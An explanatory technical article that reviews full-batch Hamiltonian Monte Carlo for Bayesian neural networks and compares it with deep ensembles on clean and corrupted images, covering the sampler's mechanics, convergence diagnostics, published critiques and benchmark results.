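# Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and deep ensembles under covariate shift

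## Bayesian networks, deep ensembles and shifted inputs

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction is an average over the outputs of all possible weight settings, each counted in proportion to its probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers had long relied on approximations of unknown quality. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, got much closer by running full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that computes each gradient on the whole training set, across hundreds of processors. On ordinary test images, their BNNs beat deep ensembles, a simpler method that trains several networks separately and averages their outputs. On images with added noise, blur or fog, the ensembles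 did better, and when these corruptions were severe, even a single conventionally trained network beat the BNNs. This result needed an explanation because robustness to unfamiliar inputs had been one of the main arguments for Bayesian methods in deep learning.

### One training set, many networks

Neural networks usually have far more weights than their training data can determine. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, call such networks underspecified because the data do not strongly favour any one setting of the weights, and settings that fit equally well can behave quite differently on new inputs. Ordinary training picks one setting and a deep ensemble picks several, while the Bayesian approach uses all of them, weighting each by its posterior probability.

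The weighing starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that describes the weights $w$ before any data come in. Here it is usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$. The network supplies the likelihood $p(y \mid x, w)$, the probability that it assigns to label $y$ for input $x$ when its weights are $w$. Given a training set $D$ of $n$ labelled examples, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

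$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)}{\int p(w')\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w')\,dw'}$$

The numerator is easy to evaluate for any particular $w$. The denominator is an integral over every setting of what may be millions of weights, and it is intractable. The prediction for a new input is the Bayesian model average (BMA), which in practice means an average over $M$ samples from the posterior:

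$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m), \qquad w_m \sim p(w \mid D)$$

HMC uses only the numerator of Bayes' rule and its gradient, so it does not have to compute the intractable integral in the denominator. The final prediction averages the predicted probabilities, not the weights.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. The denominator does not depend on $w$, so finding the MAP solution means maximising the logarithm of the numerator. For the Gaussian prior, $\log p(w)$ equals $-\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\alpha^2$ plus a constant, and the MAP solution therefore minimises

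$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the usual training loss for a classifier. The remaining term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that practitioners routinely add to reduce overfitting. McAfee and Barnes (2025) write their training loss in exactly this form in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, where they forecast El Niño with neural networks. Ordinary training with weight decay is thus an approximate search for the MAP solution, and stronger decay corresponds to a narrower prior.

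MAP training and the BMA use the same posterior, but MAP training searches for its peak while the BMA averages over all of it. In high dimensions, the peak and the average can differ greatly. Wilson and Izmailov stress that a region's weight in the average depends on its posterior mass, which is density times volume, so a broad region of fairly good parameter settings can outweigh a sharp peak.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Each of $M$ networks with the same architecture is trained on the full training set, with different random starting weights and a different random data order, and the ensemble's prediction is the simple average of their predicted probabilities. They recommended five networks. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the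 data, as is common with ensembles of decision trees, but this hurt performance. The random starting weights and shuffling already made the networks different enough. The HMC studies mostly compare against ensembles of 10 or 50 networks.

A toy example shows how much the three predictions can differ. Its network has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 15 and outputs $\sin(wx)$. The training points are $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with almost no noise. A weight fits all three points if $\sin(w) = 1$, which is true of three values in the allowed range. The prior is a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation 10, truncated to that range.

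| Weight | Output at x = −1, 0, 1 | Output at x = 1.2 | Share of the posterior | Share of uniform random starts from which gradient descent ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 ≈ 1.57 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.95 | 47% | 31% |
| 5π/2 ≈ 7.85 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.00 | 35% | 42% |
| 9π/2 ≈ 14.14 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.95 | 18% | 27% |

The MAP solution is the smallest of the three weights, because the prior favours small weights and all three fit the data equally well. It predicts 0.95 at $x = 1.2$. An ensemble with one member at each solution predicts 0, and the BMA, which uses the posterior shares, predicts 0.28. None of these predictions is the correct one, since the training points do not determine the answer at 1.2. But the ensemble and the BMA also give a spread, from −0.95 to 0.95, which shows uncertainty that the MAP prediction does not.

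### Shifted inputs and how to score them

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and test while the rule linking input to label stays the same. Training examples come from $p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and test examples from $p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. For example, a photograph of a cat in fog should still be labelled "cat", but a training set of clear photographs may contain nothing similar. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates covariate shift from a more severe case, in which the input belongs to none of the classes the network can choose from and the only sensible test is whether confidence drops. Accuracy can still be measured under covariate shift because each input has a correct label.

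Most of the evidence comes from two small image collections. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made a corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, by adding simulated noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression to the test images. It has 15 main types of corruption plus one extra in each of the four categories, all at five intensities from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). The images are for testing only, because a network trained on these corruptions would no longer be tested on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 of the types, as did the HMC study. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), the follow-up that sought the cause of the failure, used 18. Averages over "CIFAR-10-C"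 from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

MNIST is a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer (2019) created a corrupted version, *MNIST-C*, using 15 corruptions chosen from 31 candidates. The 15 include noise, fog, brightness, rotation and superimposed zigzags. Each has a single intensity, set high enough to lower a network's accuracy but low enough to leave the digit legible. A simple convolutional network classified 99.2% of the clean digits correctly but averaged 91.2% across MNIST-C, and most of its mistakes were on images that people find easy. Fine-tuning the network on all the corruptions but one raised average accuracy on the held-out corruption only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

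A domain shift is a larger change, in which the test images come from a different source. Izmailov and colleagues tested MNIST networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after cropping the images and converting them to greyscale. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, another set of natural images, and counted only the nine classes that the two sets share (CIFAR-10 has frogs where STL-10 has monkeys). It is less clear here that the labelling rule stays exactly the same, as the definition of covariate shift requires, but they note that their results do not depend on that definition.

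Researchers score predictions in three ways:

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the label with the highest predicted probability is the right one.
- Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label; higher is better.
- Expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups; lower is better.

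Ovadia and colleagues describe known weaknesses of log-likelihood and calibration error. Log-likelihood can over-emphasise very small probabilities, so a few confident mistakes may dominate it. A useless model can have perfect calibration error, for example if it predicts the overall class frequencies for every input.

### Why a fuller posterior looked safer

The argument for Bayesian averaging under covariate shift is that weight settings that fit the training data tend to agree on inputs near that data and differ on inputs further away. On distant inputs, the average therefore spreads its probability over several labels and is appropriately less confident. Wilson and Izmailov attribute the overconfidence of ordinary networks to their use of a single setting, which ignores this disagreement. They also expected averaging to improve accuracy, because an average over strong models that disagree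 in some cases should be right more often than the individual models. Both benefits depend on functional diversity, meaning how much the predictions of different weight settings differ on the same inputs. A sampler that covers more of the posterior should find more functional diversity.

The experiments available in 2020 supported the same conclusion. In the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles had the highest accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and the lowest calibration error at larger shifts. Extra capacity did not seem to be the reason, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy corruption. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence using unshifted validation images, worked well on clean data but much less well as the shift grew. Variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simple distribution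 such as a Gaussian, was the strongest method on MNIST under heavy shift, even though it had the worst accuracy on clean digits.

Wilson and Izmailov then extended deep ensembles to approximate the posterior more closely. Their method, MultiSWAG, fits a Gaussian over the weights near each independently trained network and averages predictions over samples from all the Gaussians. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, its log-likelihood was clearly better than a plain ensemble's. Since ensembles had already improved on single networks, it was natural to expect that averaging over the full posterior would help further. However, no experiment in this series had accurately sampled a full posterior on images.

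Disagreement between networks is informative about shift in at least some real problems. McAfee and Barnes trained 100 networks on simulated climate data for 1850 to 1949 and applied them to simulated years up to 2098. As warming changed the ocean and wind inputs, disagreement among the networks reliably indicated the growing forecast errors, while the individual networks' uncertainty estimates did not. This supports averaging over several models, but it is not evidence for Bayesian model averaging specifically, because the disagreement came from an ensemble.

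Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned as early as 2016 that "even exact BMA is not guaranteed" to be robust when the test domain shifts and the model is wrong about it. They added that a BNN's uncertainty depends on whether its prior is right, and that priors chosen for convenience can give unreasonable results. The toy case shows why this warning deserved more attention. All three weights fit the data equally well, so the shares of 47, 35 and 18 percent come entirely from the prior. When the data can't distinguish between weights, the BMA keeps the prior's proportions, and nobody chooses a Gaussian prior on network weights for its effect on predictions for shifted inputs such as foggy photographs.

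### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. In their account, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is soft model selection. It assumes that one setting of the weights is true and averages over settings only because the data have not yet identified the true one. An ensemble instead combines models into a more powerful model than any of its members, which should help when no single setting is true.

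Wilson and Izmailov rejected the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian methods. The members of an ensemble share one architecture and one training set, so with enough data they would converge on the same solution, as a posterior does. More importantly, the two argued, estimating the Bayesian model average (BMA) does not strictly require a faithful picture of the posterior. Parameter settings within one basin, a connected valley of low training loss, give similar predictions, so a second sample from the same basin adds much less than a sample from a new one. By this reasoning, a handful of separately trained networks can approximate the BMA better than a detailed Gaussian fit to a single basin. Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small regression problem where 200 HMC chains provided a near-exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that answer, whereas variational inference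 was badly overconfident between clusters of data and did not improve with more samples. This is good evidence against single-basin approximations but weaker evidence that ensembles are accurate, since the competitor was poor and the problem tiny. In the much larger HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues also found that ensembles were closer to HMC than variational inference was, but still distinct from HMC.

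The strongest case against the Bayesian reading comes from Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023). In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, they proved that, under technical conditions, each member ends in a given local minimum with a probability equal to the share of starting points that lead there, regardless of posterior probability. The last column of the toy table lists these shares for uniform starts. As the toy ensemble grows, its prediction at 1.2 settles near 0.04, whereas the BMA's prediction is 0.28. Wild and colleagues conclude that ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". In practice the difference may be small. They also built a noisy variant of the ensemble that does converge to the posterior, given unlimited time, and across eight regression data sets neither version was consistently better. They attribute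 this to real ensembles having few members and real networks having a great many minima, so each member settles into one minimum and stays there under either method.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by fitting the prior to the training data. If the choice of prior is unrestricted, any prior that makes the training data most probable puts all its mass on the best-fitting weight settings. The likelihood is the same at all of these, so the posterior equals the prior. In the toy case, a prior with a third of its mass on each of the three weights gives exactly the ensemble's prediction of 0. The proof is sound, but infinitely many priors satisfy the condition, and the theorem does not identify which of them predict well. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also grant that one could call such priors too strong,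 since inference does not change them. The result does not conflict with that of Wild and colleagues, who hold the prior fixed.

The relevant prior for the comparison with HMC is the fixed Gaussian one, and under it an ensemble is at best a rough approximation to the posterior. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes ensembles as both the empirical state of the art for large models and an implicit approximation to the BMA. If ensembles are robust because they approximate the BMA, an accurate BMA should be at least as robust. But a better approximation could be less robust if the robustness of ensembles comes from how they differ from the posterior. Testing these explanations requires an accurate sample from the posterior of a realistic network, and Izmailov and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had checked the popular approximations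 against one.

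## How the posterior was sampled and whether the samples can be trusted

When a BNN predicts badly, the cause may be the posterior itself or the method that approximates it. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that their BNNs predicted better when they artificially concentrated the posterior on the best-fitting weights, which should not help if the model and the prior are right. In *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, a reviewer could not tell whether this result was due to Bayes' rule or the sampler. Wenzel and colleagues had used Langevin dynamics, a simpler method related to HMC, and had left out the accept-or-reject step that corrects its errors. Izmailov and colleagues kept that step, which took an enormous amount of computation.

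### One iteration of the sampler

HMC treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle in a space with one dimension per weight. Let $f(w)$ be the logarithm of the numerator in Bayes' rule:

$$f(w) = \log p(w) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

The particle's potential energy is $-f(w)$, so more probable weight settings have lower potential energy. The particle also has a momentum $m$, with one component per weight, and a kinetic energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$.

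At the start of each iteration, the sampler replaces the old momentum with a new one, drawing every component from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, the particle would keep the same total energy and could reach only part of the posterior.

The sampler then simulates the particle's motion by a scheme known as leapfrog. Each leapfrog step of size $\Delta$ updates the momentum for half a step, the position for a full step, and the momentum for the remaining half:

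$$m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m, \qquad m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$

Each step after the first reuses the gradient from the end of the previous step, so a trajectory of $L$ steps requires about $L$ gradient evaluations. The trajectory ends at a new position $w'$ with momentum $m'$.

Finally, the sampler accepts $w'$ as the next sample with probability

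$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(f(w') - f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m' \rVert^2\right)\right\}$$

If the sampler rejects $w'$, the chain stays at $w$, which then counts as a sample once more. The exponent is the total energy at the start minus the total energy at the end. A frictionless particle conserves energy, so the sampler would always accept if the simulation were perfect, but leapfrog is only approximate. If the energy rises by 0.1, the sampler accepts with probability 90%, and if it rises by 1, with probability 37%. Together with the reversibility of leapfrog, this rule ensures that in the long run the chain visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability, but it doesn't determine how many iterations are enough.

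Izmailov and colleagues misprinted the acceptance formula in their appendix. They define $f$ as a log-density, as above, but use the ratio $f(w')/f(w)$, which would make sense only if $f$ were a density. Both values of $f$ are negative here, so the ratio gets larger when the proposal is worse. The formula also omits the factor ½ in front of $\lVert m' \rVert^2$. Their CIFAR-10 network has about 270,000 weights, so each squared momentum norm is close to 270,000, and the printed formula would give acceptance probabilities of around $e^{-135{,}000}$. A sampler using this formula would never have moved, but theirs did, so the mistake is almost certainly in the write-up, not the code.

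They also left out the accept-or-reject step during burn-in, the discarded first part of each chain. This keeps a chain from getting stuck at a bad starting point, and it doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on what happens after burn-in.

### What exact sampling rules out

The acceptance rule explains several unusual choices in the set-up. Practitioners normally compute each gradient on a minibatch, a small random set of training examples, because this takes much less computation than using all of them. In HMC, the resulting noise would disturb the particle at every step and change its energy over a long trajectory. Minibatch noise would also affect the acceptance probability, which depends on differences in $f$ of around 1, even though $f$ is a sum over the whole training set. An estimate from 128 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images has to be multiplied by about 390, which multiplies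 its error by the same amount. Samplers that use minibatches therefore usually omit the accept-or-reject step, which leaves a bias of unknown size. This was the blog reviewer's complaint.

Izmailov and colleagues also had to remove batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance over the current batch. It makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the likelihood in Bayes' rule is no longer a product of separate terms $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$. They replaced it with filter response normalisation (the "FRN" in ResNet-20-FRN, their 20-layer image network), which works on each image alone. They also replaced the usual ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth one, because leapfrog is more accurate on a smooth surface.

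The sampler used no data augmentation, such as random flips or crops of the training images. With new random versions at every step, $f(w)$ would change each time the sampler evaluated it. Fixing a set of altered copies in advance would solve this, but ten versions of one photograph would then count as ten independent observations, making the posterior overconfident. The ensembles and single networks were also trained without augmentation to keep the comparison fair, so all the methods are less accurate than they would be in normal use.

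### Settings and cost

A longer trajectory takes the particle further from its starting point but needs more gradients. Izmailov and colleagues set the length to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. The reason is easiest to see for a weight that has no effect on any training prediction. The posterior of such a weight is simply its prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, and the particle swings along that direction like a mass on a spring:

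$$w(t) = w(0)\cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, m(0)\sin(t/\alpha)$$

At time $t = \pi\alpha/2$ the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the new value is $\alpha\, m(0)$. This depends only on the fresh random momentum, so one iteration gives a draw from the prior that is independent of the old value. For weights that do affect the training predictions, the formula is only a rule of thumb.

The step size has to suit the opposite extreme. Where the data determine a combination of weights very precisely, the valley is narrow, and leapfrog becomes unstable once the step exceeds about twice the valley's width. HMC is so expensive here because the trajectory must be long enough for the widest directions while each step must be short enough for the narrowest. On CIFAR-10 the prior variance was $\alpha^2 = 1/5$ and the step size was 0.00001, which gives

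$$L = \frac{\pi\alpha}{2\Delta} = \frac{\pi\sqrt{0.2}}{2 \times 0.00001} \approx 70{,}248$$

gradients per sample, each on the full training set. There were three chains of 290 iterations. The first 50 iterations of each were burn-in, leaving 240 samples per chain and 720 in total. Altogether the run made $3 \times 290 \times 70{,}248$, or about 61 million, passes over the data. For comparison, ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network in the follow-up study took 300.

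Each sample took roughly an hour, even with the work spread over 512 TPUs, Google's specialised AI processors. At that rate, the 870 iterations would take 36 days if run one after another. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on the forum of the statistical software Stan, co-author Matthew Hoffman called the work mostly a science experiment and emphasised that it was not meant as a practical recipe.

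The follow-up study of covariate shift used much less compute. Izmailov and colleagues used smaller networks and ran a single chain of 100 iterations for each experiment, discarding the first 10. With a prior variance of 1/100, the trajectory length fell to 0.157. Most runs with a fully connected network took about 10,000 leapfrog steps per sample, and runs with a small convolutional network took 5,000. A chain finished in one and a half to three hours on eight GPUs or an eight-core TPU. They could therefore run about 100 chains and try many priors and temperatures, using roughly 1,600 GPU-hours in total.

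Running a single chain saves computation, but it means the samples can't be checked against those from another chain. Hoffman also suspects that small networks are harder to sample than large ones, because a large network's good weight settings are better connected. This is less of a concern for the fully connected MNIST network than its simple design suggests, since it has about as many weights as the ResNet.

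### Agreement between chains

The standard check on a sampler is to start several chains in different places and see whether they end up with the same distribution. The usual statistic is R-hat. Take any single number that each sample produces, such as the value of one weight or the predicted probability that a certain test image shows a cat. Let $\psi_{mn}$ be this number for sample $n$ of chain $m$, with $M$ chains of $N$ samples each. Let $\bar\psi_m$ be the mean of chain $m$ and $\bar\psi$ the mean over all chains. In its basic form,

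$$\hat R = \frac{\frac{N-1}{N}\,W + V}{W}, \qquad W = \frac{1}{M(N-1)}\sum_{m,n}(\psi_{mn}-\bar\psi_m)^2, \qquad V = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m}(\bar\psi_m-\bar\psi)^2$$

$W$ is the average variance within a chain and $V$ is the variance of the chain means. $V$ is tiny and R-hat is close to 1 if the chains all explore the same distribution, but both are large if each chain is stuck in its own region.

Izmailov and colleagues calculated R-hat for the weights and for predictions on ordinary test data. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. R-hat was also low for most weights but very large for some, and the team acknowledged that the chains fail to mix in some directions. They also plotted the posterior density on planes through three samples. The plots looked different when the samples came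 from one chain than when they came from three, which again suggests that the chains occupy separate regions of weight space.

Some participants in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* thought an R-hat limit of 1.1 was too generous, and one cited recommended limits of 1.01 and 1.05. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Izmailov and colleagues describe R-hat as a ratio of variances, whereas Stan reports the square root of that ratio. A value of 1.1 on their scale is about 1.05 on Stan's. Another participant observed that weights with no effect on the network follow the prior in every chain and so pass the test automatically. With the trajectory length chosen here, the sampler redraws such weights at every iteration, so their low R-hat values are little evidence that the other weights have converged.

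A more serious problem is that an R-hat of 1.1 allows the chain means to differ by about a third of the spread within a chain, since it corresponds to $V \approx 0.1\,W$. If the 240 samples in each chain were independent, chance alone would make the means differ by only about a fifteenth of that spread. The Bayesian model average is a mean of predicted probabilities, so two chains can pass the check with an R-hat of 1.1 and still give noticeably different averaged predictions.

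R-hat for the predictions also depends on the inputs at which it is computed. In the toy network of the previous section, with output $\sin(wx)$, three different weights fit the training data perfectly. Suppose three chains each get stuck at a different one. R-hat for the weight is very large, but the chains make practically the same predictions at the training points, so R-hat for those predictions is low. At $x = 1.2$, outside the training data, the chains predict 0.95, 0 and −0.95, and R-hat is very large again. R-hat can therefore be low on ordinary test images even when the chains disagree seriously on shifted ones.

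For the small networks, Izmailov and colleagues checked a different source of error, the number of samples in the average. They measured the accuracy of a fully connected MNIST network as the number grew:

| Test images | 10 samples | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Stripe | 28.2% | 30.1% | 34.8% | 39.3% | 38.0% |
| Impulse noise | 85.3% | 89.9% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
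| Canny edges | 58.8% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| Scale | 67.3% | 68.7% | 69.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.6% | 81.8% | 82.1% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Brightness | 23.7% | 20.3% | 22.3% | 24.1% | 23.4% |

On clean digits, 10 samples do as well as 1,200. Corrupted digits need more because individual samples disagree more about them, which makes an average over a few samples noisier. Going from 10 samples to 1,200 raises accuracy by six points under impulse noise and almost ten under the stripe corruption. The main experiments used 90 samples, and most of the improvement has happened by 100. Further samples add about three points for stripes and roughly one point or less elsewhere. Too few samples cannot explain why accuracy on brightened digits is only about 23%. However, a chain that never left one part of the posterior could produce equally stable figures, so this check does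 not replace comparing chains.

### Disagreement on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues released their samples, so others could examine them without 512 TPUs. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) examined them in about 12 hours on a single GPU for *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*. They averaged the predicted probabilities within each of the three CIFAR-10 chains, took the most probable class as that chain's prediction, and counted the images on which all three predictions matched.

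The chains agreed on 90% of the clean test images but on fewer than 60% of the images for some corruptions. Networks often assign similar probabilities to several classes when an image is corrupted, so a little sampling noise might change the predicted class. To test this, Sharma and colleagues made artificial chains by drawing samples at random, with replacement, from the first real chain. These agreed on more than 94% of images for every corruption. The procedure treats successive samples as independent, although they are not, so it probably understates the noise within a chain. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 94% and less than 60%.

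The chains also differed in accuracy. At the highest corruption intensity, the gap between chains reached 8 percentage points on some corruptions, and the second chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. Random differences would not put the same chain last each time. The second chain seems to have settled in a region of the posterior whose networks are less robust to corruption.

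Sharma and colleagues conclude that the chains do not faithfully represent the posterior's predictions and that more chains would probably find new regions. This is convincing for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and it fits the original R-hat results, which covered only clean images and used a threshold loose enough to allow sizeable differences. Their paper argues more broadly that a network needs random values for only some of its weights, and the failure of even this enormous sampling effort supports that argument. But the re-analysis does not cover IMDB, where the chains already agreed better.

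### Are the basins weighted correctly?

Lucius Bushnaq makes a more fundamental objection in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, a short LessWrong post from about four years after the HMC study. Bushnaq holds that a network's architecture provides exponentially more weight settings for simple functions than for complex ones. Simple functions tend to generalise well, so most of the posterior's mass should lie in large basins that generalise well, and Bayesian averaging should do at least as well as ordinary training. Since the HMC networks reportedly did worse, Bushnaq suspects the sampler. The chains might be jumping quickly between basins without spending more time in the large ones, which would give small, badly generalising basins too much influence. On this account, good R-hat values for predictions are little evidence that the sampler worked, because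 many different weight settings can produce the same function, and the very large R-hat values for some weights are a sign of this sampling problem. In brief replies, commenters agree with the criticism or ask for further reading, and nobody defends the sampler or offers new evidence.

Bushnaq is right about the limits of R-hat. It measures whether chains agree, and chains can agree because they share an error. If three chains in the toy example all began near $w = \pi/2$ and stayed there, R-hat would be close to 1 for the weight and for every prediction, even though that solution accounts for only 47% of the posterior.

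Bushnaq's proposed mechanism, that the chains moved too much between basins, is less plausible. The accept-or-reject step guarantees that a chain moving freely between basins would spend time in each in proportion to its posterior mass. The proportions go wrong when chains rarely cross between basins, because where each chain's samples come from then depends on where it started. Poor mixing in the weights suggests that the chains moved too little between basins.

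Chains can also mix poorly in the weights for a reason that doesn't affect predictions. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 256 neurons has about $10^{507}$ such orderings. An independent Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight gives them all the same probability, so the posterior consists of that many identical copies. No chain could visit them all, but one is enough because every copy makes the same predictions. Hoffman pointed out in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* that one could shuffle the neurons at random as part of the sampling. This would be a valid move and would easily bring R-hat for the weights close to 1, but it would not change any predictions. Bushnaq's requirement that the chains mix in weight space is therefore too strict, since they need to mix only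 between weight settings that compute different functions.

Still, these symmetries cannot be the whole explanation, because identical copies agree on every input, including corrupted ones, and the three chains clearly do not. Hoffman said much the same before the re-analysis by Sharma and colleagues. If label switching (the statisticians' name for such swaps) were the only obstacle, he said, R-hat would have been good for all the predictions. He was surprised at how well the chains agreed, but he was not sure that anyone, including his own team, had obtained an unbiased sample from a BNN's posterior.

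Bushnaq's post also says that the HMC networks generalised worse than ordinary ones, but omits that this was true only of corrupted images. If the sampler favoured basins that generalise badly, accuracy on clean images should have suffered as well. A correctly weighted sample might do better still on both kinds of image, but nobody has produced one to compare. The general premise that nothing can beat Bayesian updating depends on the prior being right, which is doubtful for a Gaussian chosen for convenience.

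Each chain probably explored one region of the posterior thoroughly and seldom or never reached the others. If so, the published average resembles an ensemble of three regions, weighted equally regardless of their true posterior mass. More chains would probably add functional diversity and make the average somewhat more accurate on corrupted images, so the HMC results may understate how robust the exact Bayesian model average is. Differences of a few points on a single corruption are therefore weak evidence about the posterior. But on heavily pixelated images, the leading example Izmailov and colleagues give, HMC trailed a single trained network by 25 points, which is three times the largest difference between chains. Their proof about weights that the training data do not constrain concerns the exact posterior, so it holds regardless of how well the chains mixed.

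## Benchmark results on clean and corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues ran their main comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, drawing 720 HMC samples and training 50 separate networks for the deep ensemble. On clean test images, HMC was slightly more accurate than the ensemble, at 89.64% against 88.49%. A single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which approximates the MAP solution, reached 83.44%. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the ensemble averaged 76.99%, the single network 71.04% and HMC 70.91%. Corruption lowered HMC's accuracy by almost 19 points, compared with 11.5 for the ensemble and 12.4 for the single network.

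HMC and the single network performed about equally on average. Their 0.13-point difference is not meaningful, because individual HMC chains differ by up to 8 points on some corruptions. HMC was clearly worse than the single network only on certain corruptions, and it must have been better on others for the averages to match. HMC's six-point deficit against the ensemble is a more reliable result, although more chains might reduce it.

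The worst case was pixelation, which lowers an image's resolution and then enlarges it back to its original size. People can still easily recognise the pixelated images, but at the highest intensity HMC classified 44% of them correctly, compared with 69% for the single network. On clean images, the same HMC samples had beaten the single network by six points.

In their follow-up study, Izmailov and colleagues explain why they did not expect such a reversal. Other researchers had found that networks that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on related, shifted data. The earlier gains from MultiSWAG under shift had also suggested that a reversal was unlikely.

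HMC's advantage on familiar data extends to text. In his thesis, *Deconstructing Models and Methods in Deep Learning* (2023), Izmailov reports that HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on the IMDB film reviews, with competitive calibration error. However, the advantage depends on having enough training data. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network on only 50 MNIST digits, HMC classified 53.4% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 66.4% for the single network. With 100 digits the scores were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were nearly equal.

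### How close the cheaper methods come to HMC

Two methods can have the same accuracy and still make different predictions, so Izmailov and colleagues also measured how far each method's predictions were from HMC's. Let $p(y \mid x_i)$ be the averaged HMC prediction for test image $x_i$, and $q(y \mid x_i)$ the prediction of another method. Over $n$ images,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_y p(y \mid x_i) = \arg\max_y q(y \mid x_i)\right]$$

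$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|p(y \mid x_i) - q(y \mid x_i)\right|$$

Agreement is the share of images on which both methods predict the same label. Total variation compares the probabilities they give to every label, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose HMC gives an image 60% cat and 40% dog, and another method gives it 90% and 10%. Both predict cat, but their total variation on that image is 0.3.

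The comparison included two common approximations to the posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) follows minibatch gradients and adds noise at every step, so the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling at a peak. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, clean | Agreement with HMC, corrupted | Total variation, clean | Total variation, corrupted |
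|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% | 0.110 | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 |

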